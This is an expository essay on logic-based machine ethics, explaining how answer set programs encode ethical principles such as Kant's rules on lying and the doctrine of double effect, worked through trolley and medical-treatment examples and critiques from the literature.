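# Why logic-based machine ethics judges an action by one ethical principle at a time, and whether it must

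## What is logic-based machine ethics, and what is the objection to it?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines take ethical considerations into account when they choose or judge actions. The machine may be a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take her medicine, a program that advises doctors, or a software agent that trades on a stock exchange. Writers also call the field computational morality or artificial morality, and their aims differ. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, list four: to equip machines to make moral decisions in a particular domain, to help or train people who make such decisions, to supply a general framework for modelling them, and to understand morality better by running models of it. Much of the work on logic programs serves the last aim, using small programs that show what a philosophical theory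 implies for a given case and don't control a robot.

In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) divide the field's methods into top-down ones, where a programmer implements an ethical theory, and bottom-up ones, where the machine learns from cases. Logic-based machine ethics is mostly top-down, though some systems learn their logical rules from examples. The programmer writes an ethical principle as a set of logical rules. An ethical principle here is a single rule of rightness that classifies an action in a situation as "permissible" or "impermissible". The programmer then adds a description of the situation and the available actions, and a general-purpose solver works out whether each action is permissible under the principle.

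Dyoub and colleagues like such rules mainly because people can read them and trace a verdict back to them. Ganascia (2007), in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, also sees a benefit in writing a theory out in logic because this makes its assumptions explicit. The solver then derives the theory's consequences automatically, so people can compare rival theories on the same case.

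### The good and the right

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) gives the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Moral philosophers separate the question of how bad theft and a child's starvation are from the question of whether the orphan may take the apple. The first belongs to a theory of the good, an account of which states, events or values are good or bad, and how much. The second belongs to a theory of the right, an account of which actions are permissible. Some philosophers hold, without contradiction, that theft is bad and that the orphan may still steal. Two people can also agree entirely about how bad theft and hunger are and still disagree about what the orphan may do.

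Cointe and colleagues' theory of the good includes moral values, such as generosity, and moral rules that directly label kinds of action good or bad, such as "lying is evil". Many philosophers would place such rules in the theory of the right.

For a consequentialist, an action is right or wrong only because of its consequences. As Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) point out in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, a consequentialist must therefore settle what is good before judging what is right, and consequentialists disagree about what is good. For utilitarians it is the happiness or well-being of sentient beings, for ethical egoists it is the agent's own interest, and for adherents of a "utilitarianism of rights" it is respect for individual rights. Consequentialists who agree on what is good can still hold different principles. An act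 utilitarian compares the orphan's options one by one and permits the theft if no other option has better consequences overall. A rule utilitarian asks which rules would have the best consequences if most people followed them. If "do not steal" is among those rules, the theft is impermissible, even when it would feed a starving child.

A deontologist judges an action at least partly by some feature of the action itself, usually by whether it falls under a duty or a prohibition. Given a rule against lying, any utterance that contains a lie is impermissible, whatever its consequences. Likewise, a flat prohibition of theft forbids the orphan to take the apple, while a code with an exception for dire need permits it. Neither verdict depends on weighing the child's hunger against the shop's loss. The right has priority over the good, meaning that an action can be wrong even if it produces the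 most good and permissible even if it produces the least. The doctrine of double effect, which permits some actions with harmful side effects, is partly deontological and partly consequentialist, because it restricts how the harm may come about and also weighs it against the benefit. Cointe and colleagues describe a further tradition, virtue ethics, in which an agent is ethical if he acts and thinks according to values such as wisdom and bravery.

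### Reading a logic program

Most of the programs at issue use answer set programming (ASP). *What Is Answer Set Programming?* (Lifschitz 2008) describes it as a form of declarative programming for difficult search problems. In declarative programming, the programmer states what a solution must look like, and a solver searches for one. *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner 2026) explains this with Sudoku. The programmer writes down that every row, column and block must contain each digit once, and the solver fills in the grid.

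Suppose the hungry child can either steal the apple or ask for it. Four lines are enough for a program that judges both options by a prohibition of theft:

```
action(steal).  action(ask).
theft(steal).
impermissible(A) :- action(A), theft(A).
permissible(A) :- action(A), not impermissible(A).
```

The first two lines are facts, which the program takes as true without conditions. The other two are rules. In a rule, `:-` means "if", with the conclusion (the head) on its left and the conditions (the body) on its right. Commas between conditions mean "and". The capital `A` is a variable, so each rule covers every action. The third line makes any action that is a theft impermissible. The fourth makes an action permissible if the program cannot derive that it is impermissible. Here `not` expresses negation as failure, which means the solver treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it.

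An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains nothing without support from them. Gelfond and Lifschitz gave the exact definition in 1988, which amounts to a test of a candidate set of statements. If a rule contains `not X`, the test deletes the whole rule when X is in the candidate, and only the condition `not X` when X is absent. It then starts from the facts and applies the remaining rules until they yield nothing new. If the result is exactly the candidate, the candidate is an answer set. For the program above, one candidate contains the three facts together with `impermissible(steal)` and `permissible(ask)`. The fourth line is deleted for stealing, because `impermissible(steal)` is in the candidate, and loses its negative condition for asking. What remains yields the same five statements, so this candidate is an answer set, and it is the only one. The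 test also excludes circular support. Eiter and colleagues show that the two rules "a if b" and "b if a" give no reason to believe either a or b.

All eight principles in the framework of Berreby and colleagues end with a clause like the fourth line, which makes an action permissible by default. A gap in the description therefore counts in favour of the action. For example, if the programmer forgets to state that stealing is theft, the program returns "permissible" for stealing.

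Defaults are useful in ethics because of exceptions. As Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, notes, many people regard ethical rules as default rules, which hold in general and tolerate exceptions. To let the starving orphan off, one can replace the third line of the program with two others:

```
impermissible(A) :- action(A), theft(A), not excused(A).
excused(steal) :- starving.
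```

Without further information, the verdict on stealing is the same as before, because nothing shows that the theft is excused. If the fact `starving.` is added, the solver can no longer derive `impermissible(steal)`, so it derives `permissible(steal)`. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can remove an old conclusion. Classical logic does not allow this. If every theft is impermissible and this is a theft, it follows that this is impermissible, whatever else one learns. A programmer in classical logic would have to write every exception into the rule and prove that none of them applied before drawing any conclusion. In ASP the list of excuses can stay open, but the formalism does not determine which excuses belong on it. Immanuel Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, so a program for Kant's view would not include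 an excuse for that lie.

ASP also has a second, stronger negation, usually written with a minus sign. `-theft(ask)` means that asking is definitely not theft, and it holds only if it is given in the program or can be derived from it. `not theft(ask)` holds as long as the program gives no way to derive that asking is theft.

A program can have several answer sets. Eiter and colleagues give the example of a man named Dilbert, who is single unless the program can derive that he is a husband, and a husband unless it can derive that he is single. Each possibility forms an answer set of its own. The same device generates choices between actions:

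```
do(steal) :- not do(ask).
do(ask) :- not do(steal).
:- do(A), impermissible(A).
```

The first two lines produce one answer set in which the child steals and one in which the child asks. The last line is a constraint, a rule without a head, which discards every answer set in which all its conditions hold. Adding these lines to the original four-line program leaves a single answer set, in which the child asks. Adding them to the version that excuses a starving thief, with `starving` as a fact, leaves both answer sets, and the program does not choose between them. If both options were impermissible, no answer set would remain.

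To apply most principles, a program also needs a way to work out what an action leads to. Many programs use the event calculus, a logical notation that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. As Shanahan describes it in *The Event Calculus Explained*, the calculus infers what is true at which time from a list of events with their times and a statement of what each kind of event changes. Anything whose value can change over time, such as the child's hunger, is called a fluent. A fluent that holds continues to hold until an event ends it, so the child stays hungry until the program records that the child eats. The programmer therefore does not have to list everything an event leaves unchanged (in Shanahan's example, that a sneeze does not unload a gun). Berreby and colleagues use a modified event calculus, written in ASP, to trace the consequences of each action before any ethical rule applies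 to it.

### The objection of 2016

The computer scientists Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier presented their paper at a 2016 conference on multi-agent systems. It is mainly about how artificial agents can judge one another. To decide whether to cooperate with another agent or punish it, an agent must be able to assess conduct that may rest on ethical convictions different from its own. They raise the objection to logic-based ethics in a short survey of earlier designs, which they sort into four families and assess by whether they meet this need.

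In "ethics by design", the designer analyses in advance every situation the agent may meet, such as those covered by an armed drone's rules of engagement, and builds in a way to avoid unethical behaviour in each. According to the paper, this can be direct and safe, but such an agent contains no explicit ethical concepts, so there is no way to measure how close its ethics is to another agent's. Casuistry infers rules from a large set of expert judgments about examples. It still depends on those experts to describe many situations, it may learn too much or too little from the examples, and it reasons by similarity to past cases, whereas a logic program would use deduction. Cognitive architectures represent the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and sometimes include a model of emotions. They can justify a decision by reference to norms, but the paper reports none that reasons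 about the ethics of other agents.

The remaining family is logic-based ethics, which Cointe and colleagues describe as the direct translation of well-known and formally defined principles into logic programming. They name Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect, and they cite three papers. Ganascia's two 2007 papers, *Ethical System Formalization* and *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying*, compare ethical systems by how they treat lying. Saptawijaya and Pereira's 2014 paper describes earlier programs for the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to save five people from a runaway trolley when doing so would kill one other person. Those programs discard any solution that violates the doctrine of double effect.

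Cointe and colleagues credit this family with formalizing theories of the right. They object that theories of the good "are commonly simply considered as parameters", meaning that the user supplies the account of what is good or bad and the program does not derive it. As a result, they write, this family "only permits to judge an option with respect to a single ethical principle."

Restricting an agent to one principle would be a serious limitation because they define judgment as the ability to pick out the most satisfying option "regarding a set of ethical principles". An agent with a single principle falls short of that definition. They also define a dilemma as a choice in which a principle, given a theory of the good, cannot indicate the best option. The agent must then turn to other principles, and their own model includes several, with a preference order among them.

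Readers can check the complaint's first claim, about parameters, by reading the programs. Ganascia, for example, states that he takes the agent's system of values as already specified. The second claim, about a single principle, is inferred from the first. The paper offers no argument for that inference beyond the word "consequently", so whether it follows still needs to be tested.

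## How is a duty or a prohibition written as a logic program?

Whether a program can use several principles depends partly on how programmers encode each one. Simple duties and prohibitions seem to be the easiest principles to encode. The ban on theft in the four-line program needed one rule, one fact about stealing and no theory of the good. Most duties are harder to encode because they have exceptions or depend on what the agent intends, and programmers have handled these complications in several ways since 2007.

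### Lying to the murderer at the door

The political writer Benjamin Constant argued against his contemporary Kant that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, so one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Ganascia used this dispute to compare three ethical systems, which he attributes to Aristotle, Kant and Constant. In each of his programs, the agent must either tell the murderer the truth or lie, and telling the truth leads to a friend's murder.

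The Aristotelian program chooses the least unjust action. An action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. Each action counts among its own consequences, so the worst consequence of lying is the lie itself, while the worst consequence of telling the truth is the murder. The programmer has to supply the comparison between them. Ganascia assumes an agent who thinks both lying and murder bad, which in shortened form looks like this:

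```
worse(lie,X) :- item(X), not better(lie,X).
worse(murder,X) :- item(X), not better(murder,X).
better(X,X) :- item(X).
```

The program treats lying as worse than anything else unless it can derive that lying is better, and it treats murder the same way. Since no fact ranks the two, the solver derives both that lying is worse than murder and that murder is worse than lying. Half of the answer sets contain the truthful answer and half contain the lie. To excuse the lie, the programmer must add the fact `better(lie,murder).` This blocks the conclusion that lying is worse than murder and eliminates every answer set with the truthful answer. The exception enters through negation as failure, as the starving orphan's excuse did. Ganascia concedes that no general principle in the system justifies the added fact.

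Kant wanted to do without such rankings. The Kantian program contains neither `worse` nor `unjust`. It tests a maxim, the rule on which the agent acts, by supposing that everyone adopts it. Here it is in simplified form, with the condition about trust as Ganascia's text explains it:

```
maxim(P,S) :- person(P), maxim(me,S).
untrusted(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trusted(P) :- person(P), not untrusted(P).
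ideal_world :- trusted(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

`S` stands for the kind of answer, and further lines make the agent adopt either truth-telling or lying as a maxim. If I adopt lying, the first line gives everyone the same maxim, so nobody is trustworthy and the constraint discards the answer set. The only answer set left is the one in which I tell the truth and betray my friend. The program can still represent individual liars, because the constraint excludes only the acceptance of lying as a rule for everyone. If a man called Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, I can't trust Peter but I can trust other people, so the answer set remains.

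This verdict depends on how the programmer describes the maxim. Here the maxim is "answer with a lie", which doesn't mention murderers. Everyone could adopt the narrower maxim "lie to a murderer who is looking for his victim" and still trust one another's ordinary statements.

Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, a master's thesis on machines and law, objects that Ganascia turns Kant into a consequentialist who rejects lying because a world without trust would be bad. For Kant, a false promise to repay a loan is wrong because it involves a contradiction in the borrower's will. If everyone made such promises, lenders would not believe them, and the promise would no longer get the money. The objection is fair as a description of the code, which rejects a world without trust but does not test whether a lie would still deceive anyone there. But the code is not far from Kant's test. A lie works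 only on a listener who trusts the speaker, so a programmer could test directly whether lies would still work.

Constant's theory has many principles, and the most specific one that fits the situation applies. In general one must tell the truth, but a more specific principle lifts this duty towards people who do not deserve the truth. With shorter names, Ganascia's version is roughly:

```
principle(truth,P) :- asks(P), not undeserving(P).
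principle(lie,P) :- undeserving(P).
undeserving(P) :- asks(P), worst_consequence(truth,C), worse(C,lie).
```

The solver now finds only answer sets in which the agent lies, and the programmer does not have to add that lying is better than murder. This is because the last line requires only that murder be worse than lying, which the program derives. The program may also derive the opposite, but no line uses it.

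The last line also ignores what the person asking has done. It makes even a child "undeserving" if the child would innocently repeat the answer within the murderer's earshot. Wright adds that Constant's principle might also permit telling the murderer the truth, but no answer set includes that possibility, so Ganascia has in effect turned a permission to lie into a requirement. Wright still thinks this program is the most useful of the three because it shows how a general duty can have a principled exception.

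### Ruling out intentional killing

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya encode a prohibition as a filter on possible decisions. They generate the decisions by abduction, which usually means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation. In their programs, the hypotheses are things the agent might do. The system assumes each in turn, derives what would follow, and discards any that lead to a forbidden result.

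They apply this to versions of the trolley problem. In the footbridge case, a man called Ian can stop the trolley by shoving a heavy man off a bridge onto the track, which kills the man and saves five others. Pereira and Saptawijaya also try a variant in which a heavy rock lies next to Ian. The central rules, condensed and in the notation used so far, are:

```
stop_train(X) :- shove(X), heavy(X).
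outcome(saved,i_kill) :- stop_train(X), human(X).
outcome(saved,ni_kill) :- stop_train(X), inanimate(X).
:- outcome(saved,i_kill).
```

The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing, and `ni_kill` marks an outcome without one. Ian can watch, shove the man or shove the rock. The constraint in the last line discards the answer set in which he shoves the man. A separate preference for fewer deaths then selects shoving the rock from the remaining options. Without a rock, the only option left is to watch while five people die. The prohibition is absolute because the program compares numbers of deaths only after applying the constraint. In a later summary, *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the constraint as capturing deontological judgment and the preference as capturing utilitarian judgment. The constraint and the preference together form their version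 of the doctrine of double effect.

Pereira and Saptawijaya treat a decision as appropriate if it matches what most people think about the case. Wright objects that the majorities are sometimes too small to support this. In one case, the side track loops back to the main line, so diverting the trolley saves the five only because it hits a man on the loop. The programs apply double effect and classify diverting it as impermissible, which matches the majority view in the experiment that Pereira and Saptawijaya rely on. But 48% of the subjects thought it permissible. Wright also cites a 2007 study by Liao and colleagues in which most people refused to divert the trolley if they had just read a case like the footbridge, but most agreed to divert it if they had just read a simpler case with a switch.

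A constraint can also express a positive duty. For example, `:- not do(help).` discards every answer set in which the agent does not help. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) propose constraints as a general way to represent obligations and prohibitions, including conflicting ones, which a programmer can include or leave out as needed. But constraints are awkward for comparing principles, because they remove the forbidden option from the results, so a second principle can't be applied to it.

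### Deriving a killing from its causes

Berreby and colleagues had a different complaint about the ban on intentional killing, arguing that the programmer has already done the moral reasoning by writing down, for each case, which outcomes count as intentional killings. Because the program does not infer this from what the action causes, it offers no basis for discussing responsibility. They added that every new scenario, dilemma or theory requires an entirely new program, even when the cases share features. Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge in their summary that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules in each case, which supports Berreby and colleagues' main point.

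The criticism is right about the simplest trolley case, in which a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where one man stands. There the programmer labels the outcome `ni_kill` by hand. The criticism is less accurate about the footbridge program, where the solver derives the label from the fact that a human body stopped the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya point out that some variants need only new facts about who or what is on the track. Still, their rules are about trolleys and heavy objects. To ban intentional killing in a hospital, a programmer would have to write new rules for what makes a death there intentional.

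Berreby and colleagues therefore keep the ethical clauses apart from the description of the case. Their own example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. The program simulates giving each treatment to 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

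Under Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because each also receives an organ from one of the 30 who died.

The first deontological principle in the framework is a code of conduct, which consists here of a single rule against killing:

```
impermissible(conduct,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).
```

Here `conduct` names the principle, and the usual default clause permits every other action. The condition `cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G))` means that in simulation S, the killing of N people in group G is a consequence of performing action A at time T. The solver finds such consequences by following a chain of events. Giving Alpha has a negative impact on 20 patients, and this impact triggers the event `kill(20,group(alpha))`, so giving Alpha is impermissible. Giving Beta or Gamma is impermissible for the same reason. The clause would work equally well for a trolley if the programmer described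 the effects of diverting it.

The verdict is crude because one death makes a treatment impermissible, however many patients it cures and whatever the doctor intends. Berreby and colleagues cite the Declaration of Geneva, a pledge for physicians, as a source for such a rule, but doctors who respect human life give risky treatments to consenting patients. The program also doesn't include withholding treatment as an option, so it gives no verdict on a doctor who lets patients go on suffering. The programmer still decides which events to call killings, so labelling the deaths `die` instead would make all three treatments permissible by default.

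### Kant's formula of the end in itself

Kant also stated his moral law as a requirement to treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. The version that Berreby and colleagues give amounts to:

```
impermissible(kant,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,E), not aim(A,E),
                         effect(E,involves(X)).
```

Read literally, the clause makes an action impermissible if it causes any event that involves at least one person and is not an aim of the action. The programmer lists the aims. In the medical example, the doctor's only aim in giving a treatment is to cure.

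All three treatments are again impermissible. The deaths alone would produce this result, because killing involves people and is not the doctor's aim, but a treatment can be impermissible without them. The program uses an event called `null` for patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged, and it defines this event as involving them too. Suppose a harmless fourth treatment cured 80 patients and left 20 as they were. The code of conduct would permit it because nobody dies, but the Kant clause would forbid it because `null(20,group(delta))` involves 20 people and is not an aim. Under this clause, a doctor may give only a treatment that cures everyone.

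The explanation accompanying the clause is narrower. It requires an action to have an impact on someone, and the unchanged patients are described as experiencing none. A programmer could repair the code by no longer counting them as involved. Unwanted side effects would still be a problem, because a drug that cures every patient but makes one feel sick for an hour affects a person in a way that is not its aim.

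The clause also permits too much. Suppose a poisoner wants only the victim's death, and this death is the only event the poisoning causes. The death is then the aim of the action, so the condition `not aim(A,E)` fails and the poisoning counts as permissible. But an action can aim at an event that affects a person without treating that person as an end in Kant's sense.

To use someone as a means, an agent must make that person contribute to some purpose. Neither the unchanged patients nor the 20 who die under Alpha contribute to anyone's cure, but the 30 who die under Gamma do, because their organs save 30 others. A clause closer to the formula would test whether an event that involves people helps to bring about the aim. The program already contains the causal information this test needs, and the framework's double-effect clause uses it.

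Even this test would leave out the word "merely". Patients use doctors as means to health without wronging them. As Wright explains the formula, a person treats someone merely as a means when she could not possibly agree to the principle of his action. The lender cannot agree to the false promise, because it works only if she doesn't know it is false. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) likewise traces the wrong of the false promise to deception and missing consent. A patient who knows Alpha's odds can agree to take it. Whether Gamma treats the patients who die merely as means depends partly on what they knew and accepted, and the program contains no facts about that.

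Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, explicitly represent the affected persons, the agent's goals and the causal influence of actions. They offer several readings of Kant's formula, including strict ones that deal with actions directly affecting oneself or others, and a wide one that maximizes the number of people whom the agent treats as ends. They report that their formalism still cannot handle one of Kant's cases satisfactorily. Berreby and colleagues present their clauses as one translation among many, and acknowledge that their framework handles intention only implicitly.

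### A duty of truthfulness without exceptions

Wright avoids most questions about intention by encoding legal duties. Wright argues that a machine should follow what Kant called duties of right, which concern outward conduct and which a state may enforce. Ethical duties also require the right motive, which nobody can enforce. Wright faults Ganascia, as well as Pereira and Saptawijaya, for ignoring this distinction and for building the answers they wanted into their programs. Wright's own programs are meant to show where rules conflict and leave the decision to a legitimate public authority, such as a court.

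The thesis applies this method to lying. Someone under oath could prevent harm to another person by giving a false answer. Wright writes down three candidate rules. One makes it obligatory to tell the truth in testimony, another makes it permissible to lie out of philanthropy (Kant's term for beneficence towards others), and a third makes such a lie obligatory. Each rule comes with a second line that allows the solver to set it aside. With plainer names, the first rule and its companion are:

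```
obligatory(truth(A)) :- testimony(A), not set_aside(r1,A).
set_aside(r1,A) :- act(A), not obligatory(truth(A)).
```

Here `r1` stands for the first rule. The two lines work like the pair that made Dilbert either single or a husband, so the rule can apply in one answer set and be set aside in another. Each of the three rules can be applied or set aside, which gives eight combinations. Further lines exclude contradictory duties, make whatever is obligatory also permissible, and require at least one rule to apply. Three answer sets remain. In one the witness must tell the truth, in another she must lie, and in the third she may lie.

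A court can then choose. If it decides that philanthropy never excuses perjury, the programmer adds a fixed exception for perjury to the two rules about philanthropy, and the only remaining answer set requires the truth. Wright thinks that Kant would have gone further and written the duty with no way to set it aside:

```
obligatory(truth(A)) :- testimony(A).
```

Any rule that conflicts with this one has to give way. The reason for leaving out the exception comes from Kant's view of law, as Wright reads him, and not from logic. Kant holds that courts could not function without an enforceable ban on perjury, which makes truthfulness in official declarations a foundation of civil society. Beneficence is an ethical duty, and people who overrode public law whenever they judged it ethically right to do so would defeat the purpose of law, which is to settle such conflicts with authority. Wright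 allows that an ethical reason to lie might in theory outweigh even this duty, but doubts that Kant would ever have accepted perjury.

Wright therefore argues that Kant, in his quarrel with Constant, used the murderer at the door to make a point about legal declarations and did not answer Constant's ethical question. This reading departs from the familiar account, in which Kant demands the truth from everyone in every situation. Wright's program follows the same reading by counting an answer as testimony only if the speaker is under oath, so the strict duty does not apply to a person who lies to a murderer on the doorstep.

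## How is the doctrine of double effect turned into a program?

A strict ban on killing forbids the bystander to divert the trolley, just as it forbids Ian to shove the heavy man off the footbridge. In experiments, most people accept the first action and reject the second, although each kills one person and saves five. The doctrine of double effect offers a reason for the difference. Thomas Aquinas already held that one act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, state four conditions for an action that has both a good and a bad effect:

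1. The action itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
3. The agent intends only the good effect, and the bad effect is at most an unintended side effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad effect.

A program needs different information for each condition. The first requires a class of acts that are bad regardless of their consequences. The second requires a way to tell whether one effect causes another, and the third requires a record of what the agent intends. The fourth requires a common measure for good and bad effects. Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs dealt with the second and fourth conditions, using a label for intentional killing and a count of deaths.

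### The trolley cases step by step

Berreby and colleagues put both trolley cases into one situation. A train is on section 0 of the main track, and five workmen are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of a side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track. Two other events occur automatically whenever their preconditions hold. `run` moves the train forward one section. `crash` occurs when the train and a group of people are on the same section. It kills the group and stops the train.

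Under a separate set of ethical rules, an event is undesirable if it directly ends a right, desirable if it directly brings one about, and indifferent if it does neither. A crash is undesirable because it ends someone's life. Throwing the switch only changes where the train is, and pushing only changes where the onlooker is, so both actions are indifferent and meet the first condition. Berreby and colleagues agree that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself.

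The rescue of the five is harder to represent, because it consists in a crash that never happens. One could simulate the situation with and without the action and compare the answer sets, but that requires a further step outside the program. Berreby and colleagues define prevention inside it, roughly as follows:

```
prevents(E1,E2) :- happens(E1), not happens(E2), precondition(F,E2),
                   transterminates(E1,F), not notprevents(E1,E2).
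```

The condition `transterminates(E1,F)` means that event E1 ends F or ends something that would have led to F. The predicate `notprevents` covers cases in which E2 lacked some other precondition anyway. For example, if the five workmen had already left the track, diverting the train would not count as preventing their deaths. The condition `not happens(E2)` requires that E2 never occur, because an action has not prevented a crash that still happens in some other way.

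Suppose the agent throws the switch at time 0. The train moves to the side track and hits the one person at time 4. Throwing the switch also removes the train from section 0 of the main track. From there it would have run on to section 4, where its presence is a precondition for the crash with the workmen. The workmen are still there and the crash does not occur, so the solver derives that throwing the switch prevents the crash.

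The program must now check whether the death on the side track is a means to this rescue. A good effect can be a desirable event that occurs or an undesirable one that does not, and a bad effect can likewise take two forms. Berreby and colleagues therefore need four rules, of which this one matters for the trolley:

```
impermissible(A) :- occurs(A,T), consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2),
                    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
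```

One rule makes an action impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. This rule doesn't apply to throwing the switch, because the crash on the side track prevents nothing. The five would be safe even if the side track were empty. The proportionality rules compare the number of people in a bad event that the action causes with the number in a good event it causes or a bad event it prevents. Here one person dies and five escape, so throwing the switch is permissible. It would be impermissible if the five were on the side track and the one person were on the main track.

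If the agent pushes the onlooker instead, the train runs to section 2 and hits him at time 2. This crash stops the train before it reaches section 4, so the solver derives that the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the workmen. The rule above therefore makes pushing impermissible. The programmer doesn't have to label the onlooker's death as intentional or as a means, because the solver derives this from the train's movements. This avoids the fault that Berreby and colleagues found in earlier programs.

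The program makes the agent choose exactly one of the two actions, so it never judges a bystander who does nothing. It also has gaps that don't show up in the standard cases. Suppose the main track is empty and the agent diverts the train onto the side track anyway. One person dies for no reason, but the program permits it because throwing the switch is not bad in itself, the death is not a means to anything, and there is no good effect for the proportionality rules to compare with the death. Berreby and colleagues later noted that the doctrine doesn't cover purely harmful actions and recommended adding a consequentialist principle that does.

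Another weakness of the comparison of numbers is that it takes events in pairs. An action that causes two crashes with three victims each and prevents one crash with five victims would pass, even though six people would die and five would be saved, because neither crash alone kills more than five.

### The three clauses of 2017

In their 2017 framework, Berreby and colleagues replaced these rules with three clauses and a default. In the notation used so far, and with some conditions reordered, they are:

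```
impermissible(dde1,A) :- act(A), bad(A,X,M).
impermissible(dde2,A) :- act(A), bad(E1,X1,M1), cons(S,A,T1,E1),
                         good(E2,X2,M2), cons(S,E1,T2,E2).
impermissible(dde3,A) :- impermissible(benefitsCosts,A).
permissible(dde,A) :- act(A), not impermissible(dde1,A),
                      not impermissible(dde2,A), not impermissible(dde3,A).
```

`X` is a number of people, and `M` is the value or right that makes an event good or bad. The first clause excludes acts that are bad in themselves. It is stricter than the 2015 rule, which allowed an act that directly violated one right if it also directly secured another.

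The second clause makes an action impermissible if it causes a bad event that leads to a good one. It covers both the condition on means and the condition on intention, because Berreby and colleagues treat intending an event as equivalent to using it as a means. Someone who uses a death to reach a goal normally intends that death, but it is much less plausible that anyone who intends a death is using it as a means. For example, a bystander may divert the trolley because he hates the man on the side track and wants to kill him. He intends the death, but it does not help to save anyone, so the clause does not apply.

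The third clause checks proportionality by using the result of a separate principle, which compares benefits with harms. That principle adds up the weights of all an action's consequences and makes the action impermissible if the total is negative. Using the total removes the problem with pairs of events and also rules out actions that only do harm.

As printed, however, the third clause never applies. It uses the name `benefitsCosts` for the principle, but the rules that define the principle use `benCosts`, and a solver treats these as unrelated names. Since no rule can establish `impermissible(benefitsCosts,A)`, the solver treats it as false for every action and never finds an action disproportionate. The program still runs and returns verdicts, because the mismatch is not a syntax error. In the medical example, it would classify treatment Alpha as permissible, although Alpha kills more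 patients than it cures and the paper's table of results lists it as impermissible. Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a version in which the names matched. Anyone who copies the clauses from the paper must change one name to match the other.

The 2017 paper also omits the 2015 paper's rules for prevention, and its second and third clauses apply only to events that occur. This causes no problem in the medical example, because a cure is an event, but in the trolley cases the benefit is a crash that doesn't happen. With the names corrected, the third clause would count the one death that the switch causes and none of the five that it prevents, so it would forbid throwing the switch. To get the usual verdicts, a programmer would have to restore the rules for prevention or add an event such as "the five are rescued".

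### Representing intention directly

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intention separately from causation. It combines the event calculus with a modal logic that has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends or ought to do. The formula `I(a,t,p)` means that agent `a` intends at time `t` that `p` be the case.

Formal versions of the doctrine use operators for knowledge and intention because ordinary logic lets one replace a name with any other name for the same thing, and this fails for states of mind. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If knowledge were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective does know it, which is a contradiction. The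 same problem arises with intention, and the operators prevent it by blocking the replacement.

An action complies with their version of the doctrine if it passes these tests:

- F1: The program cannot prove that the action is forbidden.
- F2: The net utility of the action exceeds a positive threshold.
- F3: The agent intends at least one good effect, and the program cannot prove that it intends a bad one.
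- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

For F2, the programmer assigns a utility `u(f,y)` to each fluent `f` at each moment `y`. If the agent acts at time `t`, the program looks ahead to a time horizon `H` and checks that:

```
sum over y = t+1, ..., H of
    ( the sum of u(f,y) for every f that the action starts
    - the sum of u(f,y) for every f that the action ends )  >  threshold
```

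The positive threshold makes this stricter than the programs of Berreby and colleagues, which permit an action that ends one life and saves one if the other conditions hold. F1 and half of F3 hold by default, so if the programmer leaves out a prohibition or a bad intention, the omission counts in favour of the action.

A fifth condition requires that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think earlier formal treatments missed something important here, but they leave the condition out of their program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

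Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests whether a harm is a means by removing from its description of the world every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm, then checking whether the good effect still comes about. They tried this on two scenarios in which a trolley threatens two people and a third person can die in their place. If the agent throws a switch, the two survive even when the third person is missing from the description, so that person's death is a side effect. If the agent pushes the third person onto the track, removing that person leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the death is a means. They admit that the test is crude. When someone breaks a window with a bat, the blow and the breakage both involve the window, so removing everything involved in the blow also removes the window that would break.

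In the simulations, a death has a utility of −1 and the threshold is 0.5. Both actions pass F1, F2 and F3, and pushing fails only F4, so the explicit intentions make no difference to the two verdicts. The programmer specifies both that the agent ought to save the two people and that the agent believes it ought to. From these inputs, the program derives that the agent intends to save them. It derives no intention to kill the third person from either description, even when the agent pushes him in front of the trolley.

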